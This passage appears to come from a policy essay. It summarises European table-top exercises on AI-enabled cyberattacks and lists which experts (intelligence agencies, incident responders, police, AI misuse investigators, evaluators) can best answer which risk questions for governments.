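Governments may have to act before any of this is settled. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional government-backed model for large-scale attacks. The officials had no baseline for how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks and had to rely on the developer's own assessment of the risk.

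The officials also had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. Better experts alone would not have solved this, because an expert's answer can change a decision only if someone has worked out what action each possible answer would lead to. The officials wanted governments to agree on crisis thresholds in advance.

### Which questions to ask whom

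| Kind of expert | Questions they can answer best |
|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | How often do top-tier operations fail, and what would a state attempt if it had more staff or more zero-days? |
| Incident responders | How do established criminal groups get in, how long do they take, and what does a break-in cost the victim? |
| Police | How many criminals try and fail, and what stops them from making money? |
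| AI companies' misuse investigators | Which parts of an attack do people give to a model, and which do they still do themselves? |
| AI evaluators | What can the model do alone, how much does it help people of known skill, and what does it add to the models they already have? |
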